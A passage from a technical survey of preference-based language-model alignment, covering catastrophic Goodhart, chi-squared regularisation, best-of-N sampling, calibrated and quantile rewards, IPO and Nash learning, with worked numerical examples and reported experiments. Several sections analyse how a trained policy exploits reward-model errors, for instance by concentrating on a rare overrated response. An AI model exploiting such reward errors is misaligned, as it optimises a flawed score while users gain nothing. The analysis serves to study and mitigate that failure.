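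Nearly all of this policy's responses are the same as before, so its quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's average true reward must return to the reference model's as the divergence goes to zero. The score can therefore rise without limit while people get no benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

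In this case, the sum Z is infinite at every β by the definition of a heavy tail, so there is no tilted distribution and J has no maximum. The theorem shows that useless policies with excellent scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case the true reward might grow too. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence, where they expect a policy to gain more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from improving its ordinary answers. They support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

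"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring text also found nothing that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, but the KL divergence would be 13.35 because the Llama model was so unlikely to write that string.

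Strictly, a model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many responses, so their reward scores have a maximum. The practical question is whether the scores look heavy-tailed up to very large values. Tests of two fairly small reward models can't establish this for other reward models, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed.

If these tails are typical, they don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error and the true reward depend on each other, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad. Errors that average zero at every level of quality aren't enough to prevent this problem. In their counterexample, the true reward V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary responses, with V between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Selecting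 for ever higher scores then favors ordinary responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward approaches 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. Either way it stays bounded, whereas with independent normal errors it would rise without limit.

A bounded reward rules out heavy tails altogether, but it doesn't solve the problem of D, whose error of 20 is finite.

### Chi-squared regularisation

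The KL penalty is weak against rare responses because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The policy that nearly always answers D makes D about a million times more likely than the reference does, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 13.7. At β = 1, the penalty is therefore smaller than D's apparent reward of 20.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence

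½ Σ π_ref(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²,

which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. It therefore grows with the same coverage coefficient that limits how well the reward model's accuracy carries over. With β multiplying the sum of the two divergences, the new target is π_ref(y) w(y), where w(y) solves

w(y) + log w(y) = (r(y) − c)/β

and the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. For low rewards, w behaves like the exponential in the tilted distribution. For high rewards, it grows only in proportion to the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the target can raise a response's probability by a factor of order 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone.

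At β = 0.5, the new target for the running example is (0.173, 0.345, 0.482), close to the tilted distribution at β = 1. But when the reward model wrongly gives D a score of 20, D's probability is now below 0.004% instead of 99.4%. The extra penalty doesn't help with the earlier error on A, because A is already common under the reference model. Overrating A by 2 still raises its probability to 0.63, about the same as before. Developers can correct errors on common responses like A by collecting more comparisons, and the penalty is strongest on rare responses, for which comparisons are hardest to get.

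The DPO version, χPO, requires changing one line of code to replace the log of the probability ratio in the implied reward with the ratio plus its log, and to clip the implied reward gap. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with β chosen suitably, χPO's average reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π* by an amount of order √(C(π*)/n). For a given accuracy, matching the policy that always answers C therefore takes about three times as many comparisons as matching the tilted distribution. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst coverage of any policy the network can represent. *SquareχPO* (2025), a variant for private or corrupted labels, also points this out.

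Their theorem still assumes Bradley–Terry choices, a network that can represent the new target, and bounded implied rewards. The error bound also includes a factor of exp(2R), which is about 55 for rewards between 0 and 2. The best β depends on C(π*), which developers don't know in advance.

They illustrate the difference with a safe response worth 0.5, which the reference model writes half the time, and two rare responses, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare response is worth 1, and every other response, including the second rare one, is worth 0. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The reward model has to rate one of them excellent, so it may then give that rating to the wrong one. The table shows the targets when this happens.

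| β | KL penalty: share on the wrong response | KL penalty: average true reward | Both penalties: share on the wrong response | Both penalties: average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.002 | 5% | 0.47 |

The untrained model averages 0.255, so training with the KL penalty alone at β = 0.1 makes the model worse. This training also lowers the safe response's probability from 0.50 to 0.40, although under the Bradley–Terry model people choose that response over anything else in the data about 62% of the time. With a well-chosen β, the KL penalty alone does almost as well as both penalties together at this sample size, but the range of safe β values is much narrower.

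The experimental results are similar. Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained Pythia-1b to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline. At β = 0.05, the win rates after one pass through the data were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, they were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. At β = 0.005 and four passes, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. Part of the gap arises because the same β regularises more strongly in χPO. The two methods were about equally good at their best settings, but χPO was clearly more tolerant of a poor choice of β or too much training.

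### When an imperfect reward is good enough

A reward model can give the wrong target distribution and still rank the best response first. In the running example, errors below 0.5 leave C on top, even though they can change its target probability a lot. Kang uses this distinction to explain why "greedy" alignment, which optimises the current reward estimate without extra caution about its errors, works well. He judges a fitted reward model only by its top-ranked response. With n comparisons, the expected loss by this measure shrinks exponentially in n, while the known guarantee for the loss in J shrinks like 1/n. If the model keeps collecting comparisons of its own responses, the total loss over all rounds stays bounded.

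These results hold only if the class of reward functions contains the true one and every function in the class scores its best response above all others by at least a fixed margin. Two paraphrases of the same answer could easily violate the second condition. The exponential rate can also be very slow. If two candidate rewards differ only on D, about two comparisons in a million involve D, so even a hundred thousand comparisons would probably not distinguish them. Apart from the proofs, Kang's evidence is a controlled simulation.

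An imperfect reward model can also help to collect better data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, suppose that developers have several reward models of unknown quality and can still ask people for comparisons. They prove that a policy π with a high J must cover the tilted distribution p well:

Σ p(y)²/π(y) ≤ 1 + κ (J(p) − J(π))/β,

where κ is about exp(2R/β) for rewards between 0 and R. Without the KL penalty this would fail, since two policies that always give different answers can be almost equally good while neither covers the other.

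Their algorithm therefore picks the source policy with the highest estimated J, uses it to generate responses for people to compare, and later switches to policies learned from the accumulated data. A simpler version picks the source policy by win rate, and they report that it improved learning in summarisation experiments with T5 models. The imperfect reward only speeds up the search, and human comparisons still determine the final target.

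Even the policy trained with A overrated by 2 covers the correct target fairly well. At β = 1, the left side of the inequality is 1.8, while the bound is 28. At β = 0.1, κ is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the inequality guarantees useful coverage only for policies that are almost exactly optimal.

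## Rewards trusted for their order but not their size

Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, but its numbers mean nothing beyond the ranking. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C are then no better than 0, 1 and 4, which give the same ranking. A policy that always answers B averages 1 on both scales, while a policy that answers A or C with equal probability averages 1 on the first scale and 2 on the second. Average reward is therefore not a sensible way to compare policies, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

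A target distribution stays the same under every order-preserving change of the reward if it depends only on how responses rank. Two examples are always giving the highest-reward response and sampling from the top half of the reference model's responses. The tilted distribution can change because it also depends on the size of the reward differences, as the first section showed.

Win rates also depend only on the order of the rewards. A policy's win rate against the reference model is the probability that its response has a higher reward than one drawn from the reference, with ties counting half. A beats nothing and ties with another A half the time, so its win rate is 0.25. B beats A and ties with B, which gives 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. C beats both A and B and ties with C, which gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90. A policy's win rate is the average of these three numbers, weighted by how often it produces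 each response.

### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest method that uses only the order needs no training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. To find its distribution, let F(y) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all score lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. The best draw is therefore y with probability

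F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

as long as no two responses have the same reward. In the running example, F is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. Best-of-2 gives A a probability of 0.5² = 0.25, B a probability of 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39, and C the remaining 0.36. The rewards enter this calculation only through their order, so squaring them leaves the result at (0.25, 0.39, 0.36).

| Target | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL divergence from the reference | Win rate |
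|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | (0.25, 0.39, 0.36) | 0.14 | 64.0% |
| Tilted, β = 1.5 | (0.27, 0.32, 0.41) | 0.15 | 64.4% |
| Tilted, β = 1 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 0.32 | 71.1% |
| Best-of-4 | (0.06, 0.35, 0.59) | 0.56 | 77.3% |
| Reference without A | (0, 0.60, 0.40) | 0.69 | 75.0% |

Many papers calculate the KL divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. In the example, the formula gives 0.19 for N = 2, while the true divergence is 0.14. As N grows, the true divergence approaches log 5 ≈ 1.61, the divergence of always answering C, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the reference model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in N draws, which is normal for long answers but not for a question like "What is the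 capital of France?" Earlier comparisons that relied on the formula therefore sometimes made best-of-N look worse than it was, but never better.

The win rate of best-of-N is at most N/(N + 1), because the best of N draws is compared with one more draw from the same model. Ties lower the win rate, so best-of-2 wins 64% of the time here instead of 67%.

The last row of the table comes from resampling until the reward reaches a threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. Best-of-4 has a higher win rate than rewind-and-repeat at a lower KL divergence. Their examples show the same advantage, though they add that rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for the same computation.

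### How close is best-of-N to a tilted distribution?

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, look for the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. Since the win rate is an average over the policy's responses, this problem has the same form as maximising J, and its solution is a tilted distribution in which each response's win rate replaces its reward.

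Best-of-N comes very close to this optimum. When each response has a negligible probability, best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7%, while Gui and colleagues' formulas give 67.6% for the optimal policy at the same KL divergence. This gap is the largest for any N. In the three-response example, the gap is about 0.2 percentage points.

When there are many responses and each is rare, best-of-N multiplies the reference probability of a response at reward quantile q by N q^(N−1). A reward of log q with β = 1/(N − 1) produces the same tilt. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, if ties never occur, best-of-N exactly matches the tilted distribution for the original reward only when that reward equals a constant plus β(N − 1) log q. We have no reason to expect an arbitrary reward model to have this form.

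The two methods agree more generally on very long responses. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) finds that the KL divergence per token between them goes to zero as length grows, if tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to tokens that depend on their recent context. But N has to grow exponentially with length. At a KL budget of 0.1 per token, a 100-token response needs N = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Even a small divergence per token can also add up to a large one over the whole response.

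According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-N with a fixed N can't approximate an arbitrary tilted distribution. The paper's alternative picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward. Its divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks like 1/N, but it depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Best-of-Poisson, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), instead draws a random number of responses. Once rewards are converted to quantiles, its distribution is nearly indistinguishable from the optimal tilted distribution.

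Ignoring the size of rewards also limits the damage from a rare, overrated response, because best-of-N can't raise any response's probability more than N-fold. The overrated response D from the previous section, which dominated the tilted distribution, gets a probability of at most four in a million under best-of-4. This limit doesn't protect against a reward model that misranks common responses. If the model ranks A first, best-of-2 gives A a probability of 0.75.

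Best-of-N requires N responses for every answer, so Gui and colleagues train a model to imitate it. Supervised training on the best responses has the right target but gave only marginal improvements, because it discards every other sample. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst response. To match the best-of-N distribution, training should raise the log of the ratio between the best response's probability and the worst's by an average of (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or about 18 for N = 8. Because this target is finite, the ratio does not grow without limit, as it can under DPO when labels are unanimous. On a dialogue dataset with N = 8, BoNBoN reached high win rates while changing response length less than competing methods.

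### Calibrated rewards

InfAlign, a framework from Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, builds invariance into the reward itself. Its calibrated reward for a response y is the win rate used above:

c(y) = P(r(z) < r(y)) + ½ P(r(z) = r(y)),

where z is a response from the reference model. If m is any strictly increasing function, then m(r(z)) < m(r(y)) exactly when r(z) < r(y), and the same goes for ties. Both probabilities are therefore unchanged when m(r) replaces r, and so is every target calculated from c. If every response is very unlikely, c is simply y's quantile, and its values for reference responses are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 whatever the reward model or prompt.

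With c as the reward, J becomes the win rate minus β times the KL divergence. At β = 0.5, the target for the running example is (0.26, 0.35, 0.39), which is close to the best-of-2 distribution.

Calibration still gives each response a number, but the reference model now determines the gaps between those numbers. The gap between two neighbours in the ranking is half their combined reference probability, so B is 0.40 above A and C is 0.25 above B.

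Balashankar and colleagues estimated c by comparing each response with 100 reference responses to the same prompt. They also plotted score against rank for ten prompts, using a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons. The relation differed considerably from prompt to prompt, so using one β for all prompts would have optimized some more strongly than others for no obvious reason.

### Training for best-of-N at deployment

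A developer who plans to use best-of-N with the trained model cares about the best of several attempts. Balashankar and colleagues show that the right reward for a response y is then the derivative of the deployed system's win rate with respect to π(y), evaluated at the optimal policy. The reward and the optimal policy depend on each other, so the developer has to solve for both together.

Suppose the trained model and the reference model will each use best-of-2. Starting from the reference probabilities, this rule puts B 0.32 above A and C 0.60 above B, compared with gaps of 0.40 and 0.25 before. At β = 0.5, the target probabilities of A, B and C move from (0.26, 0.35, 0.39) to (0.30, 0.27, 0.43). A gains probability along with C because only the better attempt counts, as under the max@k objective. The KL divergence stays at about 0.14, and the best-of-2 win rate rises from 65.6% to 66.7%.

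For responses spread continuously over quantiles, the slope of the ideal reward at quantile q is

N² q^(N−1) G(q)^(N−1),

where G(q) is the share of the trained policy's responses below q. If the policy is still close to the reference, G(q) is about q. For N = 4, the slope is then 0.25 at the median and 8.5 at the 90th percentile, so training concentrates on making very good responses more likely. The opposite applies to an attacker who samples N responses and uses the most harmful one. Here the slope is 8.5 at the 10th percentile and 0.25 at the median.

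Finding the ideal function requires repeated calculation, but simple exponentials came close in simulations. The practical method, InfAlign-CTRL, uses exp(10c) for best-of-4 and −exp(−10c) for worst-of-4, then trains with ordinary PPO. Because the simulated trade-off doesn't depend on the reward model or the reference model, developers can choose the function before training anything.

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S on dialogue and summarisation data and judged its outputs with a larger PaLM-2 reward model. Compared with the best existing method, their method had best-of-4 win rates up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries, and worst-of-4 win rates up to 5% higher for harmlessness. Calibration without further transformation also improved the ordinary win rate on both dialogue tasks and matched existing methods on summaries.

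These are upper ends of ranges, and the judge agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time. The transformation also amplifies errors in c. When the true quantile is 0.95, estimating it from 100 reference responses gives a standard error of about 0.02, enough to change exp(10c) by roughly a quarter.

### Quantile rewards and the normalising constant

Knowing how rewards are distributed also makes it possible to calculate Z, which DPO can only cancel. The tilted formula gives

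β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z,

so if Z were known, a model could learn from single responses instead of pairs. Estimating Z directly is rarely feasible, because Z is the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses and a few extreme rewards dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that, for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

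Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with q(y), the fraction of reference responses that score no higher than y. If rewards vary continuously, q is uniform between 0 and 1, and Z is an easy integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β (exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss for one response is then the squared difference between the two sides of the earlier equation:

(q(y) − β log Z − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))².

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. The target distribution multiplies the probability of a top-ranked response by 10 and that of a median response by 0.07. This is close to best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here. The formula for Z doesn't apply to rewards with only a few possible values, such as a verifier's 0 and 1, so Matrenok and colleagues derive Z separately for those.

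The same substitution works for any function of q, including log q, which reproduces best-of-N exactly. In preliminary experiments, log q did slightly worse than q.

The main comparison covers two models and two chat datasets, with 225 training runs per algorithm. The baselines are DPO, SimPO and REBEL. REBEL fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward, so it uses reward sizes. The chat rows give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last row gives the average percentage of tests that the generated programs passed.

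| Task | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7 | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 |

Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's results to its use of absolute rewards instead of preferences, but a quantile contains only information about order. The best Magpie-Air models also used a single reference response per prompt, so the estimated quantile was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. QRPO's finite target for every response seems to better explain its advantage over DPO, whose labels came from a reward model and so were always unanimous. The comparison with REBEL is some evidence that discarding reward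 sizes does little harm on these tasks, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

Using more reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference model itself, where finer distinctions between quantiles matter. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, since nearly all the training responses ranked near the top.

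### Good enough instead of as good as possible

Order alone can't tell a developer when a response is good enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a good response as one that a person would prefer to a chosen reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r(y) − r₀), where σ is the logistic function and r₀ is the reference response's reward. Conditioning the reference model on a good response gives a tilted distribution at β = 1 with the reward

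u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r₀).

Other values of β strengthen or weaken the conditioning. With r₀ = 1, the chances that A, B and C are good are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Multiplying by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives (0.31, 0.35, 0.34). C is only slightly more common than A, because its advantage over B is now much smaller than under the original reward.

This transformation preserves the order of responses, but the target depends on the sizes of their rewards. Squaring the rewards, for example, changes the target to (0.28, 0.32, 0.40). Subtracting r₀ removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. Without that step, a curved function like log σ would produce different targets from equally valid versions of the same reward model.

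Well below r₀, u rises almost one-for-one with the reward, and well above it u is nearly flat. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the original reward multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart.

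The flattening doesn't stop a small β from concentrating the policy, however. At β = 0.2, the transformed target is already (0.01, 0.18, 0.81).

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM-2 model separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference response was a variation on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, r₀ was the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's own responses. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence, according to two judges. It also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, habits that the original rewards encouraged. Subtracting r₀ without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected from the algebra, and applying the log-sigmoid with r₀ fixed at zero made results worse.

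### Combining several rewards

When several rewards are combined, knowing how each one orders the responses is no longer enough to rank them. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both. The first has the higher total, 3 against 2. Taking the square root of the helpfulness scores preserves their order but reverses the order of the totals, which become 1.73 and 2. Someone therefore has to decide how much helpfulness can compensate for harm.

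Adding log-sigmoid rewards is one such decision. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum is the log of the probability that the response is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of being good on each measure with one that has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The original Bradley–Terry rewards add up to the same total for both. The transformed rewards favour the balanced response, whose probability of being good in both respects is 0.81 rather than 0.45, or 1.8 times as high.

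In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of the original ones, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N with up to 191 samples. With a single reward, an order-preserving transformation can't change which sample best-of-N selects, so the best-of-N improvement must come from how the two rewards combine. They attribute much of the gain in reinforcement learning at high KL divergence to reduced exploitation of the reward models.

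*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows a similar shape from economics, where an extra unit of a good is usually worth less to someone who already has plenty. Above a threshold, the paper's function grows like a logarithm. Below it, each lost point of reward counts double in the paper's chosen setting. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 0. Both total 1. Applying the function only to harmlessness, with a threshold of zero, changes the totals to −1 and 1.

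They applied this function only to the harmlessness reward when training Gemma 2B. Another language model judged the result less harmful than the model trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons, excluding ties, and more helpful in 52%. Without the extra penalty below the threshold, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model dodged questions. This is surprising, since a weaker penalty should make evasion less attractive. Using a threshold of zero for every prompt has the same weakness as fixing r₀ at zero.

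### When size matters

Suppose that A contains dangerous instructions and deserves a reward of −100 instead of 0, while B and C keep their rewards of 1 and 2. The order is the same, so best-of-2 still gives A a probability of 0.25, and the calibrated target at β = 0.5 still gives it 0.26. The tilted distribution at β = 1 gives A a probability of almost zero. Best-of-7 would bring A below 1%, but it would give A the same probability if A ranked last only because of a spelling mistake.

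Ignoring size also changes the model unnecessarily. If the rewards were 0, 0.001 and 0.002, the tilted distribution at β = 1 would be almost the same as the reference model, but best-of-2 would still move it to (0.25, 0.39, 0.36). Balashankar and colleagues showed that for long responses, the KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward. A calibrated target therefore moves the model equally far on every prompt, including prompts where the reward model's rankings are mostly noise.

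Calibration can make the most serious failures the hardest to penalise. Suppose one in 1,000 responses from the reference model is dangerous, and the ten ranked just above it are only clumsy. The dangerous response has a calibrated reward of about 0.0005, and the clumsy ones average 0.006. At β = 0.1, this difference lowers the probability of the dangerous response relative to the clumsy ones by only about 5%. The difference in reward shrinks as the reference model gets better at avoiding danger.

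## Preferences that no reward function can represent

A preference model reads a prompt and two responses together and directly estimates the probability that a person would choose the first, whereas a reward model scores each response separately. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) build a preference model by fine-tuning a language model to name the better of two responses. They randomly swap the order so that the model doesn't learn to favour the response shown first. The only constraint on these probabilities is that the probability of choosing y over y′ and the probability of choosing y′ over y add up to one.

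### A cycle and its Bradley–Terry fit

Suppose people choose C over B, B over A, and A over C, each 70% of the time. No reward function can produce these choices, because C would need a higher reward than B, B than A, and A than C.

If every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, just as it would if people had no preferences among them. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Here each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so it wins half overall, which is what equal rewards would give. The tilted distribution is therefore the same as the reference model, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), at every β.

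Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that the fit changes if some pairs are missing. If nobody compares A with C, the fit puts C 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above A. It therefore predicts that 84% of people would choose C over A, although 70% choose A. The target at β = 1 becomes (0.22, 0.31, 0.48). If the missing pair is B and C instead, the target is (0.39, 0.54, 0.07).

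A cycle can arise even if every annotator is consistent, a result known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses C, B, A from best to worst, another ranks them B, A, C, and a third ranks them A, C, B. Two of the three prefer C to B, two prefer B to A, and two prefer A to C. The cycle persists if a larger group replaces each annotator, as long as each group makes up less than half of the population.

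These rankings give majorities of 67%, not 70%. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in the cycle, so in a population of consistent people the three percentages add up to at most 200. In the example they add up to 210, so at least a tenth of the annotators must have cyclic preferences of their own. Psychologists have long asked whether individuals do. Pásztor and colleagues cite work that found cycles in human feedback and in labels from language models, but we can't infer from this how common cycles are in ordinary preference data.

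### Identity Preference Optimization

One way to do without rewards is to use win rates against a fixed comparison model, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed. In Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a response's win rate is

w(y) = Σ μ(y′) P(y over y′),

where μ is the comparison model. The target is the tilted distribution with w(y) in place of the reward. If μ is the reference model, IPO is ordinary penalised RLHF with an unusual reward, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it.

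With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and Bradley–Terry choices, the win rates of A, B and C against the reference are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. These are closer together than the 0.25, 0.65 and 0.90 in the previous section, because people now sometimes choose the response with the lower reward. The IPO target is (0.43, 0.32, 0.26) at β = 1 and (0.03, 0.18, 0.79) at β = 0.1. IPO therefore moves the policy much less from the reference than RLHF at the same β, and its target differs from RLHF's even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

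Azar and colleagues derive both methods from one objective, which averages a function Ψ of the preference probability over the comparison model's responses. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average is the reward minus a constant, and the target is the one RLHF and DPO share. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is IPO. The log-odds place great weight on near-certain preferences. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.6% increases the log-odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%.

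The log-odds also become infinite when everyone agrees, which is why DPO's reward gap has no limit on unanimous pairs. A win rate can't exceed 1, so IPO can multiply the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most exp(1/β). Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first, so their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25. IPO's target gives the first response 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so it becomes very concentrated only when the developer chooses a small β. DPO's target gives the first response 100% at every β.

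Like DPO, IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Let h be the log of π(y_w)/π(y_l) minus the log of π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l), where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1, training on a pair with unanimous labels stops when h reaches 5. When labels disagree, the squared loss averages them. If 73% of annotators choose C over B and there are no other responses, the best h is 0.23/β, which is the difference in win rates divided by β. With more responses, the loss recovers the win rates only if annotators compare independent draws from the comparison model.

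Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses. When one response won all its comparisons, DPO converged to always giving that response, whatever the value of β. When a response never won, DPO drove its probability to zero. IPO stayed near the reference policy in both cases if β was large.

Their example with a cycle is less convincing. Of its four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first. But if all pairs are equally common, a fitted Bradley–Terry model matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins. It therefore gives the fourth response the highest reward, since the fourth wins 2.25 of its three comparisons on average and the first only 1.49. With a uniform reference, DPO should then favour the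 fourth as well. The reported difference probably comes from the sampled data or from incomplete training.

### Playing against an opponent that also improves

In the three-response cycle, A wins 48% of comparisons with responses sampled from the reference model, B wins 56% and C wins 46%. As β falls, IPO's target therefore concentrates on B, even though 70% of people would choose C over B. B has the highest win rate only because it beats A, which the reference model generates half the time.

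Nash learning replaces the fixed comparison model with a second policy that is also trying to win. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define a game in which one player chooses π, the other chooses π′, and the first player's payoff is

P(π over π′) − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π′, π_ref).

The first player tries to raise this number and the second tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own policy. The KL terms ensure that there is exactly one equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy, π*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a von Neumann winner. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the version with a KL penalty as a quantal response equilibrium.

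If the second player stays at π*, the first player's task is to maximise J with the win rate against π* as the reward. The solution is a tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y over π*)/β) / Z.

π* appears on both sides, so it has to be found by solving an equation, like GRPO's stationary policy. In the cycle, if the policy gives A, B and C probabilities a, b and c, the win rates against it are 0.5 + 0.2(c − b) for A, 0.5 + 0.2(a − c) for B and 0.5 + 0.2(b − a) for C. Without a penalty, the equilibrium gives each response probability one-third, and each wins half the time. With a penalty, the solution lies between that equilibrium and the reference model.

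| β | Bradley–Terry reward, all pairs equally common | IPO | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.49, 0.32, 0.19) | (0.49, 0.32, 0.19) |
| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.38, 0.50, 0.12) | (0.36, 0.41, 0.23) |
| 0.01 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.00, 1.00, 0.00) | (0.33, 0.35, 0.32) |

At β = 1 the choice of method hardly matters, because win rates differ too little to move the policy far. At β = 0.01, a policy that always answers C would beat IPO's target 70% of the time, but no policy can beat the Nash equilibrium much more than half the time.

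Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects the diversity of people's preferences better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward selects a single response, and a tiny change in the size of one group switches it to another, while the equilibrium shifts smoothly. But the reward maximisation in their comparison has no KL penalty. If one group's share falls one percentage point below a third and the other two share the difference, the highest and lowest rewards differ by only about 0.02. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, this changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 1.2, so RLHF's target also shifts smoothly.

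The equilibrium mixes responses because preferences cycle, not because people disagree. If there are only two responses and 60% of people prefer the first, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives the first response. Matching the population's 60–40 split requires a different target.

Maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can also lead to different policies when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, if the network can't represent every policy. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a policy that must make the first twice as likely as the second. The policy that gives only the first two responses, in that ratio, has the highest average reward, 0.73. But people would prefer the third response to one drawn from this policy 50.5% of the time.

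### Finding the equilibrium

Training a model against its latest version can make it circle around the equilibrium. Standard methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory.

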